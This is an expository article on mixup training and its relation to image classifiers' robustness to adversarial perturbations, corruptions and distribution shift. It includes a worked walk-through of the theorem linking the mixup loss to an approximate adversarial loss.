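# Mixup and robustness to adversarial perturbations and distribution shift

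## What mixup does and how robustness is measured

Mixup is a method for training classifiers, mostly image classifiers, on weighted averages of pairs of examples instead of on the examples themselves. Zhang, Cisse and colleagues (2017) proposed it in *mixup* as a form of data augmentation, which enlarges a training set with altered versions of its contents, that needs little extra computation. They claimed several benefits, including better accuracy on ordinary test images and more resistance to adversarial examples, which are inputs altered very slightly, often invisibly, to make the classifier get them wrong. The claim about adversarial examples is still in dispute. A 2021 theorem relates the mixup loss to an upper bound on the loss under small adversarial perturbations, yet networks trained with mixup alone fail almost completely against attacks that take more than one step. "Robustness"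 also covers several properties besides resistance to attack, and a method can improve one of them without changing the others.

### From single examples to blended pairs

Take a training set of $n$ pairs $(x_i, y_i)$. Each $x_i$ is an image written as a list of pixel values, and each $y_i$ is a list with a 1 in the position of the correct class and 0 everywhere else. The network $f$ turns an image into a probability for every class, and a loss $\ell$ measures how far those probabilities lie from the label. The usual choice is cross-entropy, which for an ordinary label equals minus the logarithm of the probability given to the correct class. Empirical risk minimisation (ERM), the standard way to train, looks for the network with the smallest average loss:

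$$R(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(f(x_i), y_i)$$

This sum depends on $f$ only at the $n$ training points. As Zhang and colleagues objected, a network with about as many parameters as there are examples can therefore make the sum small by memorising them. The sum also does not constrain the network's output even a short distance from those points.

Mixup changes where the network trains. At each step it draws two examples at random, together with a number $\lambda$ between 0 and 1, and forms

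$$\tilde{x} = \lambda x_i + (1-\lambda)x_j, \qquad \tilde{y} = \lambda y_i + (1-\lambda)y_j$$

The network then trains on $(\tilde{x}, \tilde{y})$ as if it were an ordinary example.

Suppose there are three classes (cat, dog, bird) and images of only three pixels. The cat image is (0.9, 0.2, 0.5) with label (1, 0, 0), the dog image is (0.1, 0.8, 0.5) with label (0, 1, 0), and $\lambda$ comes out as 0.7. The first pixel of the blend is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66, the second is 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.38, and the third stays at 0.5. The label becomes (0.7, 0.3, 0). Cross-entropy on this blend is $-0.7\log p_{\text{cat}} - 0.3\log p_{\text{dog}}$, which is smallest, at about 0.61, when the network outputs 70% cat and 30% dog. If the network outputs 99% cat and 1% dog, the loss is about 1.39, whereas the same output on the unmixed cat image would give a loss of 0.01. Lamb, Verma and colleagues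 (2019), in *Interpolated Adversarial Training*, write mixup as a weighted average of two losses, one per original label, which is equivalent for cross-entropy.

The weight $\lambda$ follows a Beta($\alpha, \alpha$) distribution, which is symmetric on $[0, 1]$, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the mixing. At $\alpha = 1$ every value of $\lambda$ is equally likely. Below 1, $\lambda$ is usually close to 0 or 1, so most blends closely resemble one of the two original examples, and as $\alpha$ goes to 0 mixup becomes ERM. Large values of $\alpha$ push $\lambda$ towards one half, and in the limit the network trains only on equal averages of two examples. Models described as "trained with mixup" can therefore differ considerably in mixing strength. For example, Zhang and colleagues used $\alpha = 1$ on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, but 0.2 or 0.4 on ImageNet, which has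 about 1.3 million training photographs in a thousand classes.

Mixup takes a few lines of code. The program shuffles a batch of examples and blends the original batch with the shuffled copy. Each example's partner can come from any class, so on a balanced ten-class dataset about nine in ten blends combine different labels. Mixup has many variants, which *A Survey on Mixup Augmentations and Beyond* (Jin, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) sorts into families. For instance, CutMix pastes a rectangle of one image into another, and Manifold Mixup blends the features inside the network. "Mixup" alone refers to the original method, which blends raw inputs and labels in the same proportion.

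### Why its inventors expected robustness

Zhang and colleagues proposed mixup because training on blends encourages a network to behave almost linearly between training points, with outputs that change in proportion as the input moves from one image to the other. They argued that this linearity removes needless oscillation in the regions that ERM leaves unconstrained.

The other reason concerns the input gradient $\nabla_x \ell$, the list of rates at which the loss changes as each pixel changes. For a small perturbation $\delta$,

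$$\ell(f(x+\delta), y) \approx \ell(f(x), y) + \nabla_x \ell \cdot \delta$$

so a smaller gradient leaves a small perturbation less to work with. When they compared two CIFAR-10 networks at points between training images, the mixup network had the smaller gradients. They described mixup as penalising the gradient along the most plausible directions, by which they meant the directions towards other training points.

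Linearity keeps gradients small along the line between two training images. If a class probability falls from 1 to 0 over a distance $D$, its slope must reach a magnitude of at least $1/D$ somewhere, and a linear function never exceeds that. However, this argument only limits the slope along that line. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers (32 × 32 pixels in three colours), an attacker may change all of them independently, and there is no reason to expect the most damaging change to point towards another training image.

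Linearity is recommended here as a protection, but *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) had blamed adversarial examples on networks being too linear, because a linear function of very many inputs can add up thousands of tiny changes into one large change. The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because such changes do less damage to a linear function with a gentle slope than to one with a steep slope. The linear explanation is also contested. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested it on trained networks and found more nonlinearity in the direction of an attack than in a random direction.

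### Measuring the worst case

The adversarial loss replaces the loss at each example with the largest loss that any allowed perturbation can produce:

$$R_{\text{adv}}(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} \ell(f(x_i+\delta), y_i)$$

*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) bases its account of adversarial robustness on the maximum loss that any allowed perturbation can cause. If that maximum is near zero, no attack within the radius $\epsilon$ can succeed, including attacks nobody has invented yet.

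The radius means nothing without a norm, that is, a way of measuring the size of $\delta$. Two are in common use:

$$\|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_k \delta_k^2}, \qquad \|\delta\|_\infty = \max_k |\delta_k|$$

The $\ell_2$ norm is ordinary straight-line distance, and the $\ell_\infty$ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value. With pixel values between 0 and 1, common radii on CIFAR-10 are 0.5 in $\ell_2$ and 8/255 in $\ell_\infty$, which allow quite different perturbations. Changing all 3,072 values by 8/255 satisfies the $\ell_\infty$ limit but gives an $\ell_2$ length of about 1.74, well over the 0.5 allowed. A change of 0.5 to one value is within the $\ell_2$ limit but about sixteen times the $\ell_\infty$ limit. A robustness figure therefore can't be interpreted without its norm and radius.

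For a deep network nobody can compute the maximum exactly at reasonable cost, so researchers run attacks that search for a bad perturbation. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) of Goodfellow and colleagues treats the loss as linear around $x$. Under an $\ell_\infty$ limit the best response to a linear function is to move every pixel by the full $\epsilon$ in whichever direction raises the loss:

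$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \epsilon\,\text{sign}(\nabla_x \ell(f(x), y))$$

FGSM uses only the sign of the gradient, so it takes a full-sized step however small the gradient is, as long as it is not zero.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps of size $\eta$ and recomputes the gradient after each one:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^{t} + \eta\,\text{sign}(\nabla_x \ell(f(x^{t}), y))\right)$$

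The projection $\Pi$ returns the image to the permitted region, which in the $\ell_\infty$ case means clipping each pixel to within $\epsilon$ of its original value. The search often starts from a random point inside the region, and careful evaluators restart it several times. I-FGSM is an older name for the same idea, usually starting from the clean image. These are white-box attacks, meaning that the attacker can read the network's weights. A black-box attacker works only from the network's outputs, or builds adversarial images on another network and hopes that they transfer.

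Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the network still classifies correctly after a stated attack at a stated radius. It can overestimate robustness but not underestimate it, because an attack may miss adversarial examples that exist, while any it finds are real. Every published figure is therefore an upper limit on the network's accuracy against a perfect attacker.

Croce and Hein (2020) introduced AutoAttack in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* to try to reduce that bias. It runs four attacks with fixed settings and counts an image as broken if any of them succeeds. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, starting large and halving it when progress stalls. One of these uses cross-entropy loss, and the other uses a ratio of differences between the network's raw class scores, which stays the same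 when all the scores are multiplied by a constant. The third attack, FAB, looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the decision. The fourth, Square Attack, uses random search and no gradients.

The variety of attacks in AutoAttack matters more than the strength of any one of them. Croce and Hein ran the ensemble on 49 deterministic defences and measured lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported for all but one. The difference was more than ten percentage points in 13 cases. They offered AutoAttack as a minimum test, not as the ultimate attack. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, scores each defence with AutoAttack and also lists its best known robust accuracy. It covered more than 120 defences according to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022).

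### When gradients mislead the attack

Most of these attacks follow gradients, and a network's gradients can fail to lead them to adversarial examples that are close to the input. This is called gradient masking. Croce and Hein describe a simple case with the cross-entropy loss. If a network gives its chosen class a probability extremely close to 1, the gradient of the loss is so small that the computer rounds it to zero, and PGD has no direction to follow. Multiplying all the raw class scores by a large constant is enough to cause this. Measured robustness then goes up, even though the network makes the same decisions and has the same adversarial examples as before.

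*Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy* (2021) stresses that a training method can cause gradient masking by accident. This is awkward for mixup because small gradients were part of the original case for its robustness. A small gradient at $x$ is consistent with a loss that is flat across the whole permitted region, but also with one that is flat at $x$ and rises steeply a little further away. Only a search of the region can tell the two apart.

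Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, listed five warning signs:

- A one-step attack does better than a many-step attack. The longer search should win, so it has probably become stuck.
- A black-box attack does better than a white-box attack, although the white-box attacker knows strictly more.
- An attack with no limit on the perturbation still fails on some images. With unlimited changes, any classifier should break.
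- Random sampling within the radius turns up adversarial examples that the gradient-based attack missed.
- A larger radius does not raise the attack's success rate.

A network that shows one of these signs is suspect, but one that shows none may still have obfuscated gradients. Athalye and colleagues warned that the list might not catch every case, and Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, found a defence that passed all five checks even though it obfuscated gradients. The defence injects random noise into a network's weights or internal signals. Under ordinary PGD, the noisy network appeared more robust than the same network without noise. When they averaged each gradient over repeated draws of the noise before taking a step, it was less robust. Following up a suspicion usually means designing a stronger attack for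 the particular network, which *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) describes as slow and often far from obvious.

Adversarial training is the main defence against which mixup must be compared. At every training step, it attacks the current network, usually with PGD, and trains it to give the perturbed images their original labels. Mądry and colleagues describe this as a min-max problem, in which the attack approximates the largest loss within the perturbation radius and the training step lowers that loss.

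### Corruption and natural shift

Outside security settings, inputs are more often degraded by ordinary causes, such as a dirty lens, than by an adversary. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) formally defines adversarial robustness as accuracy under the worst perturbation for a particular classifier, and corruption robustness as average accuracy over a set of alterations chosen without regard to the classifier.

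Their benchmark ImageNet-C takes the ImageNet validation images and applies 15 kinds of synthetic corruption:

| Category | Corruptions |
|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian, shot, impulse |
| Blur | defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom |
| Weather | snow, frost, fog, brightness |
| Digital | contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation, JPEG compression |

ImageNet-C applies 15 kinds of corruption at five levels of severity, which makes 75 altered versions of the ImageNet validation set. CIFAR-10-C applies the same design to CIFAR-10. The rules discourage training on the benchmark's own corruptions but allow other distortions. Blending two photographs is not one of the 15 corruptions, so the benchmark is a fair test of networks trained with mixup.

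Some corruptions are harder than others, so the standard score divides by the errors of AlexNet, an early convolutional network that serves as a fixed reference. If $E_{s,c}$ is the network's error rate on corruption $c$ at severity $s$, then

$$\text{CE}_c = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}^{\text{AlexNet}}}, \qquad \text{mCE} = \frac{1}{15}\sum_{c} \text{CE}_c$$

The mean corruption error (mCE) is normally quoted as a percentage. AlexNet scores 100 by construction, and lower is better. A network whose error rates were always three quarters of AlexNet's would score 75, which does not mean that it misclassifies 75% of corrupted images. Some papers, such as *CEB Improves Model Robustness* (2020), also report the plain average of the error rates, which is not directly comparable with mCE.

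mCE also falls when a network becomes more accurate on all images, including clean ones. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore defined a relative version, which subtracts the clean error from each error term in the numerator and denominator to measure how much a network's performance drops under corruption.

In natural distribution shift, the test images are unaltered but arise differently from the training images. They may be photographs of the same classes collected years later, or they may come from another domain, such as drawings instead of photographs, or from another hospital's scanner. The mixture of groups may also change. Suppose a classifier is right on 98% of a majority group and 60% of a minority group. Its accuracy is 96.1% when the groups are in proportions of 95 to 5 and 79% when they are equal, even though the classifier and the images are the same. Natural shifts have no radius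 or severity level. Researchers compare accuracy before and after the shift, look at accuracy on the worst group, or measure effective robustness, which is accuracy beyond what a model's ordinary test score would predict.

Goodfellow and colleagues observed that random noise mostly cancels out while a chosen perturbation accumulates. An invented example based on this observation shows how results under the three conditions can differ. Three linear classifiers score a 10,000-pixel image of a cow. Each multiplies the pixels by weights and adds up the results, and a positive score means "cow". Classifiers A and B give every pixel a weight of +0.01 or −0.01. Classifier C gives 100 pixels a weight of +0.1 or −0.1 and ignores the rest. A scores 0.3, all of it from the cow. B and C each score 0.6, with 0.2 from the cow and 0.4 from the grass behind it.

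| Test | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean image | right (0.3) | right (0.6) | right (0.6) |
| Independent noise, standard deviation 0.3 per pixel | wrong 16% of the time | wrong 2% of the time | wrong 2% of the time |
| Worst $\ell_\infty$ perturbation, $\epsilon = 0.03$ | wrong (0.3 − 3.0) | wrong (0.6 − 3.0) | right (0.6 − 0.3) |
| Sand instead of grass, which reverses the background's contribution | right (0.3) | wrong (−0.2) | wrong (−0.2) |

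The noise typically moves each of the three scores by 0.3, because the effect of independent errors scales with the square root of the sum of squared weights, which is 1 in each case. The attacker pushes every pixel in the harmful direction, which moves the score by $\epsilon$ times the sum of the absolute weights. That sum is 100 for A and B but only 10 for C. B's error under noise is about one-seventh of A's, but B is no more robust to the attacker and misclassifies the cow on the beach, which A classifies correctly. C withstands the attacker at this radius, but it has the same 2% error under noise as B and also misclassifies the cow on the beach.

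## The proof that the mixup loss bounds an approximate adversarial loss

Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2020), in *How Does Mixup Help With Robustness and Generalization?*, proved the theorem that connects mixup with adversarial attacks. The paper appeared at ICLR in 2021, and its first author is not the Zhang who proposed mixup. If a classifier gets every training example right and some further conditions hold, the quadratic approximation of its mixup loss is at least as large as the quadratic approximation of its adversarial loss at a certain radius. Training that makes the approximate mixup loss small therefore also limits the approximate adversarial loss.

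The proof is simplest for logistic regression with two classes. The label $y$ is now a single number, 0 or 1. As in the cow example, the classifier is linear: its weights $\theta$ give an image the score $f(x) = \theta \cdot x$, and a positive score means class 1. The function $g(s) = 1/(1+e^{-s})$ turns the score into a probability of class 1, and cross-entropy becomes

$$\ell(f(x), y) = \log\left(1 + e^{f(x)}\right) - y f(x)$$

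For an example with label 1, a score of 2 gives a probability of 0.88 and a loss of 0.127, while a score of −2 gives a loss of 2.127. The score has no constant term, so the decision boundary passes through the origin.

### From mixed labels to displaced images

The label enters this loss only through the product $y f(x)$, so the loss on a blend is again a weighted average of two losses:

$$\ell(f(\tilde{x}), \tilde{y}) = \lambda\,\ell(f(\tilde{x}), y_i) + (1-\lambda)\,\ell(f(\tilde{x}), y_j)$$

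The loss stays the same on average if each blend's mixed label is replaced with an ordinary one, chosen at random to be $y_i$ with probability $\lambda$ and $y_j$ otherwise.

Heads is more likely when $\lambda$ is large, so the values of $\lambda$ that come with heads are larger than usual. The density of Beta($\alpha, \alpha$) is proportional to $\lambda^{\alpha-1}(1-\lambda)^{\alpha-1}$, and looking only at heads multiplies it by $\lambda$:

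$$\lambda^{\alpha-1}(1-\lambda)^{\alpha-1} \cdot \lambda = \lambda^{\alpha}(1-\lambda)^{\alpha-1}$$

Up to a constant, this is the density of Beta($\alpha+1, \alpha$). Statisticians call this property conjugacy: a Beta distribution remains a Beta distribution after one observes a coin toss. On tails, the label belongs to $x_j$, whose weight in the blend is $1-\lambda$, and that weight also follows Beta($\alpha+1, \alpha$). The tails case is therefore the heads case with the two images exchanged. Since mixup draws $(i,j)$ as often as $(j,i)$, both cases contribute equally, and the mixup loss becomes

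$$L_{\text{mix}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{E}_{\lambda, r}\,\ell\big(f(\lambda x_i + (1-\lambda) r),\, y_i\big), \qquad \lambda \sim \text{Beta}(\alpha+1, \alpha)$$

Here $r$ is a random training image and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over $\lambda$ and $r$. The identity is exact, so mixup has the same average loss as a procedure that moves each image part of the way towards a random training image without changing its label.

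Write $u = 1-\lambda$ for the fraction of the distance that the image moves. Its mean is

$$\bar{u} = \frac{\alpha}{2\alpha+1}$$

which is 1/3 at $\alpha = 1$ and 1/7 at $\alpha = 0.2$. It approaches 1/2 as $\alpha$ grows. These displacements are large. At $\alpha = 1$, $u$ exceeds one half a quarter of the time, so a quarter of the displaced images contain more of $r$ than of $x_i$ and still have the label of $x_i$.

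Archambault, Mao and colleagues had already found this identity in *MixUp as Directional Adversarial Training* (2019). They defined a training scheme that perturbs an example toward another random example and keeps the first example's label. If mixup draws $\lambda$ from a density $p(\lambda)$, their scheme has the same expected loss when it draws $\lambda$ from the density $\lambda\,(p(\lambda) + p(1-\lambda))$. When $p$ is Beta($\alpha, \alpha$), this second density is again Beta($\alpha+1, \alpha$). Their proof works for any loss that is linear in the label, including cross-entropy with many classes.

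Archambault and colleagues call the scheme adversarial because the image moves while its label stays the same, which discourages the classifier from placing a boundary very close to the data. But ordinary adversarial training searches for the direction that raises the loss most, whereas here the direction is random, so the name suggests more protection than the identity can establish. They also measured only the error on clean test images, not resistance to an attack. Mixup reduced this error from 5.53% to 4.17% on CIFAR-10 and from 24.93% to 21.94% on CIFAR-100. A generalisation that sets the label weights separately from the image weights changed these errors by less than a tenth of a percentage point. Zhang, Deng and colleagues added a comparison between the random displacements and the worst perturbation.

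### Expanding the mixup loss

For a given $x_i$ and $r$, the loss at the displaced image $x_i + u(r - x_i)$ is a function of the single number $u$. A Taylor expansion approximates it from its value, slope and curvature at $u = 0$. Averaging the expansion over $u$ and $r$ gives Lemma 3.1 of the paper:

$$L_{\text{mix}} \approx \tilde{L}_{\text{mix}} = L_{\text{std}} + \mathcal{R}_1 + \mathcal{R}_2 + \mathcal{R}_3$$

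$L_{\text{std}}$ is the ordinary ERM loss on the unmixed examples. Write $g_i$ for the predicted probability $g(f(x_i))$ and $\bar{x}$ for the average training image. With the logistic loss, the other terms are

$$\mathcal{R}_1 = \frac{\bar{u}}{n}\sum_i (g_i - y_i)\,\nabla f(x_i)\cdot(\bar{x} - x_i)$$

$$\mathcal{R}_2 = \frac{\mathbb{E}[u^2]}{2n}\sum_i g_i(1-g_i)\,\mathbb{E}_r\left[\big(\nabla f(x_i)\cdot(r - x_i)\big)^2\right]$$

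$$\mathcal{R}_3 = \frac{\mathbb{E}[u^2]}{2n}\sum_i (g_i - y_i)\,\mathbb{E}_r\left[(r-x_i)^{\top}\,\nabla^2 f(x_i)\,(r-x_i)\right]$$

The term $\mathcal{R}_1$ is the rate at which the loss rises as each image moves towards the average image $\bar{x}$, multiplied by the mean displacement. The direction is towards $\bar{x}$ because the random partners average out to it. The factor $g_i - y_i$ is the prediction error, so an image that the classifier gets right with near certainty contributes almost nothing.

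$\mathcal{R}_2$ penalises the squared gradient of the score, but only in the directions in which the training images differ. The penalty fades as the classifier becomes confident, because the factor $g_i(1-g_i)$ falls from its maximum of 0.25, when the classifier is undecided, to 0.105 at a score of 2 and about 0.002 at a score of 6.

$\mathcal{R}_3$ involves $\nabla^2 f$, the matrix of second derivatives that describes the score's curvature. The prediction error and the curvature can each be positive or negative, so $\mathcal{R}_3$ may lower the loss instead of raising it. It is zero for logistic regression, whose score is linear.

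A Taylor expansion is reliable when $u$ is small, but here $u$ averages a third at $\alpha = 1$ and can come close to 1. Zhang, Deng and colleagues therefore tested the approximation on "two moons", a toy dataset of two interlocking crescents. They trained a logistic regression and a two-layer network, once with the real mixup loss and once with $\tilde{L}_{\text{mix}}$, and the loss curves stayed close together. The result is encouraging, but two moons has only two input dimensions.

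### Expanding the adversarial loss

The same expansion applies to an attack. When a perturbation $\delta$ changes the input of a linear classifier, the score changes by $\theta\cdot\delta$, and to second order

$$\ell(f(x+\delta), y) \approx \ell(f(x), y) + (g - y)\,\theta\cdot\delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,g(1-g)\,(\theta\cdot\delta)^2$$

where $g$ is the predicted probability at $x$. Suppose that the attacker may choose any $\delta$ with $\ell_2$ length up to $\epsilon$. Then $\theta\cdot\delta$ can be at most $\epsilon\|\theta\|_2$ in size, and it reaches that value when $\delta$ points along $\theta$ or directly against it. The quadratic term is the same for both directions, so the attacker picks the one that makes the linear term positive. For an example with label 1, that means moving against $\theta$ to lower the score. A single perturbation maximises both terms at once, and the approximate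 adversarial loss (Lemma 3.2 of the paper) is

$$\tilde{\ell}_{\text{adv}}(\epsilon; x, y) = \ell(f(x), y) + \epsilon\,|g - y|\,\|\theta\|_2 + \frac{\epsilon^2}{2}\,g(1-g)\,\|\theta\|_2^2$$

The linear term contains the size of the prediction error, as $\mathcal{R}_1$ does, and the quadratic term contains $g(1-g)$, as $\mathcal{R}_2$ does. The remaining step is to compare the factors that multiply these quantities.

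### Matching the terms

Start with $\mathcal{R}_1$. The proof assumes that the training data are centred, so that $\bar{x} = 0$. Then

$$\mathcal{R}_1 = \frac{\bar{u}}{n}\sum_i (y_i - g_i)\,\theta\cdot x_i$$

The assumption that the classifier is right on every training example comes in here. If $y_i = 1$, both $y_i - g_i$ and the score $\theta\cdot x_i$ are positive. If $y_i = 0$, both are negative. Every product in the sum is therefore positive (or zero, for an example exactly on the boundary), and the sum equals

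$$\mathcal{R}_1 = \frac{\bar{u}}{n}\sum_i |g_i - y_i|\,|\theta\cdot x_i|$$

The size of the score is $|\theta\cdot x_i| = \|\theta\|_2\,\|x_i\|_2\,R_i$, where $R_i = |\cos(\theta, x_i)|$ measures how closely the image lines up with the weights. So $\mathcal{R}_1$ equals the linear term of the adversarial loss when the radius for the $i$-th example is $\bar{u}\,\|x_i\|_2 R_i$.

$\mathcal{R}_2$ takes two inequalities. Expanding the square inside it gives

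$$\mathbb{E}_r\left[\big(\theta\cdot(r-x_i)\big)^2\right] = \mathbb{E}_r\left[(\theta\cdot r)^2\right] + (\theta\cdot x_i)^2 \ge (\theta\cdot x_i)^2$$

There is no cross term because the data are centred. The other inequality is a case of Jensen's inequality: the average of a square is at least the square of the average, so $\mathbb{E}[u^2] \ge \bar{u}^2$. Together they give

$$\mathcal{R}_2 \ge \frac{1}{2n}\sum_i g_i(1-g_i)\,\bar{u}^2\,(\theta\cdot x_i)^2$$

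and the right-hand side is the quadratic term of the adversarial loss at the same radius as before. The Jensen step gives away more when the mixing is weak. For this distribution $\mathbb{E}[u^2]$ equals $\bar{u}/2$, which is 1.5 times $\bar{u}^2$ at $\alpha = 1$ and 3.5 times $\bar{u}^2$ at $\alpha = 0.2$.

The proof relies on centring, although the theorem does not list it as a condition. The bound can fail without it. For example, if a training set consists of copies of one image, blending changes nothing, so the mixup loss equals the standard loss, but a perturbation can still raise the loss. Subtracting the average training image from every input meets the condition.

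### The theorem

Let $d$ be the number of pixel values and suppose that every training image has an $\ell_2$ length of at least $c\sqrt{d}$ for some positive constant $c$. Theorem 3.1 holds for logistic regression with centred data and weights $\theta$ that classify every training example correctly:

$$\tilde{L}_{\text{mix}} \ge \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\tilde{\ell}_{\text{adv}}\left(\epsilon_{\text{mix}}\sqrt{d};\, x_i, y_i\right), \qquad \epsilon_{\text{mix}} = R\,c\,\frac{\alpha}{2\alpha+1}, \qquad R = \min_i |\cos(\theta, x_i)|$$

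The paper also gives a tighter version in which each example keeps its own $R_i$. The factor $\sqrt{d}$ makes the result also apply to the $\ell_\infty$ norm, because a perturbation that changes no pixel by more than $\epsilon_{\text{mix}}$ has an $\ell_2$ length of at most $\epsilon_{\text{mix}}\sqrt{d}$. If $c$ is as large as the data allow, $c\sqrt{d}$ is the length of the shortest training image, and the $\ell_2$ radius is $\bar{u} R$ times that length. This radius is always less than half the distance from the boundary to the nearest training example. Zhang, Deng and colleagues offered the theorem to explain why mixup helps against small attacks, which tend to be single-step ones such as FGSM.

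For logistic regression, a shorter argument reaches the same conclusion without Taylor expansions. When the data are centred, the random partners cancel out on average, so the displaced versions of $x_i$ average to $(1-\bar{u})\,x_i$, the original image shrunk towards the origin. The logistic loss of a linear score is convex, so its average over the displaced versions is at least its value at this shrunken image. Shrinking the image reduces the size of its score by the fraction $\bar{u}$, and so does an attacker who moves the image that fraction of the way to the boundary by the shortest route. The true mixup loss is therefore at least the true adversarial loss when the attack radius for each example is $\bar{u}$ times its margin (its distance to the boundary).

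Mixup's displacements in random directions can bound an attack in the worst direction because, averaged over partners, they move each example towards the centre of the data. For a linear classifier whose boundary passes through that centre, this move shrinks the margin of every correctly classified example by the same proportion. This argument requires the loss to be convex in the image, which a deep network's loss generally is not.

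### A check on two points

Take two training examples that average to zero, $x = (2, 1)$ with label 1 and $-x = (-2, -1)$ with label 0. Let $\theta = 0.4 \times (2, 1) = (0.8, 0.4)$ and $\alpha = 1$. The scores are 2 and −2, so the classifier gets both examples right. By symmetry, the loss is the same for each, so we only need to consider $x$.

The prediction error is 0.1192 in size, and $g(1-g)$ is 0.1050. At $\alpha = 1$, $\bar{u} = 1/3$ and $\mathbb{E}[u^2] = 1/6$. This gives

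$$\mathcal{R}_1 = \tfrac{1}{3} \times 0.1192 \times 2 = 0.0795$$

For $\mathcal{R}_2$, the partner $r$ is $x$ itself half of the time, which changes nothing. The other half of the time it is $-x$, whose score differs by 4. The average squared difference is $(0 + 16)/2 = 8$, so

$$\mathcal{R}_2 = \tfrac{1}{2} \times \tfrac{1}{6} \times 0.1050 \times 8 = 0.0700$$

The length of $x$ is $\sqrt{5} = 2.236$ and $\theta$ points in the same direction, so $R = 1$ and the radius in the theorem is $2.236/3 = 0.745$. The weights have length 0.894, so a perturbation of that size can lower the score by $0.745 \times 0.894 = 2/3$.

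| | Standard loss | Linear term | Quadratic term | Approximate loss | Exact loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixup, α = 1 | 0.1269 | 0.0795 | 0.0700 | 0.2764 | 0.3197 |
| Adversarial, $\ell_2$ radius 0.745 | 0.1269 | 0.0795 | 0.0233 | 0.2297 | 0.2340 |

The bound holds: the mixup loss is larger than the adversarial loss, both for the approximate losses (0.276 against 0.230) and for the exact ones (0.320 against 0.234). The linear terms are equal because both images have the same length and are parallel to $\theta$. The gap between the approximate losses therefore comes entirely from the quadratic term, which is three times as large for mixup. Jensen's inequality accounts for a factor of 1.5, and omitting the spread of the partners' scores accounts for a factor of 2.

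The weights $\theta = (1, 0)$ give the same two scores, so every loss in the table stays the same. The distance from the examples to the boundary falls from 2.236 to 2, and the radius shrinks in proportion, from 0.745 to 0.667. Weaker mixing also shrinks the radius. With the original weights and $\alpha = 0.2$, the radius is 0.319, the approximate mixup loss is 0.191 and the approximate adversarial loss is 0.165.

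Making $\theta$ negative shows why the classifier has to be right on the training examples. With $\theta = (-0.8, -0.4)$, the classifier gets both examples wrong, and the standard loss is 2.127. Moving an image towards the centre then reduces its loss, so $\mathcal{R}_1$ is negative and the approximate mixup loss is 1.610. The bound fails because this is less than the approximate adversarial loss at the same radius, which is 2.737.

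### Networks with ReLU units

Theorem 3.3 extends the result to networks built from linear layers, max-pooling and rectified linear units (ReLUs), which pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero. Such a network is piecewise linear. It divides the space of images into regions, and within each region the score is an ordinary linear function of the pixels. If the layers have no constant (bias) terms, this means that

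$$f(x) = \nabla f(x)\cdot x, \qquad \nabla^2 f(x) = 0$$

everywhere except on the borders between regions. A single unit $\max(0, w\cdot x)$ shows why. When it is active, its gradient is $w$ and its output is $w\cdot x$. When it is inactive, both are zero. A bias would add a constant to the output without changing the gradient, and the first equation would fail.

With these two properties the proof goes through as before, except that each example's own gradient $\nabla f(x_i)$ takes the place of $\theta$. The second derivatives are zero, so $\mathcal{R}_3$ vanishes. The product $\nabla f(x_i)\cdot x_i$ in $\mathcal{R}_1$ is the network's score, which has the right sign whenever the network classifies $x_i$ correctly. The inequality then has the same form as in Theorem 3.1, with

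$$R = \min_i |\cos(\nabla f(x_i), x_i)|$$

The loss is still logistic, so the theorem covers two classes. The definition just before the theorem has a stray factor of $d$ in the quadratic term of the adversarial loss. That factor is absent from both the expansion above the definition and the proof.

The result depends more on the approximation here than in logistic regression. Both expansions use the gradient at $x_i$ as if the network were linear everywhere. But a blend that lies a third of the way to another photograph is usually in a different linear region, where the gradient may be quite different. The attacker's perturbation may also move the input into another region if the regions are small.

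### The expansion by Carratino and colleagues

Carratino, Cissé and colleagues (2020), in *On Mixup Regularization*, independently derived a different expansion of the mixup loss. (Cissé is also one of the inventors of mixup.) They leave the labels mixed. Whenever $\lambda$ is below one half, they swap the two examples, so that $x_i$ always has the larger weight. Let $\bar{\lambda}$ be the average of that larger weight, which is 3/4 at $\alpha = 1$. Mixup then has the same loss as ordinary training on the shrunken pairs

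$$\bar{x} + \bar{\lambda}(x_i - \bar{x}), \qquad \bar{y} + \bar{\lambda}(y_i - \bar{y})$$

with random noise on both the image and the label. The noise has an average of zero, and its two parts are correlated, because the label moves towards another class exactly when the image does. In the example with two points, $(2, 1)$ with label 1 becomes $(1.5, 0.75)$ with label 0.875. Under the identity with displaced images, the average image is $(1.33, 0.67)$ and its label remains 1. Both descriptions are exact, so mixup is no more "really" a perturbation of images than it is a softening of labels.

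The two use Taylor expansions around different points. Carratino and colleagues expand around the shrunken pair, which is at the centre of the noise, while Zhang, Deng and colleagues expand around the original example, which is off-centre. Expanding around the centre should be more accurate, and it is in the two-point example, where it gives a mixup loss of 0.316 and $\tilde{L}_{\text{mix}}$ gives 0.276, against an exact value of 0.320. On a more realistic problem, Carratino and colleagues trained LeNet, a small convolutional network, on CIFAR-10 with their approximate loss, after dropping its penalty on second derivatives because it made training unstable. The network's training loss, test loss and accuracy closely followed those of real mixup.

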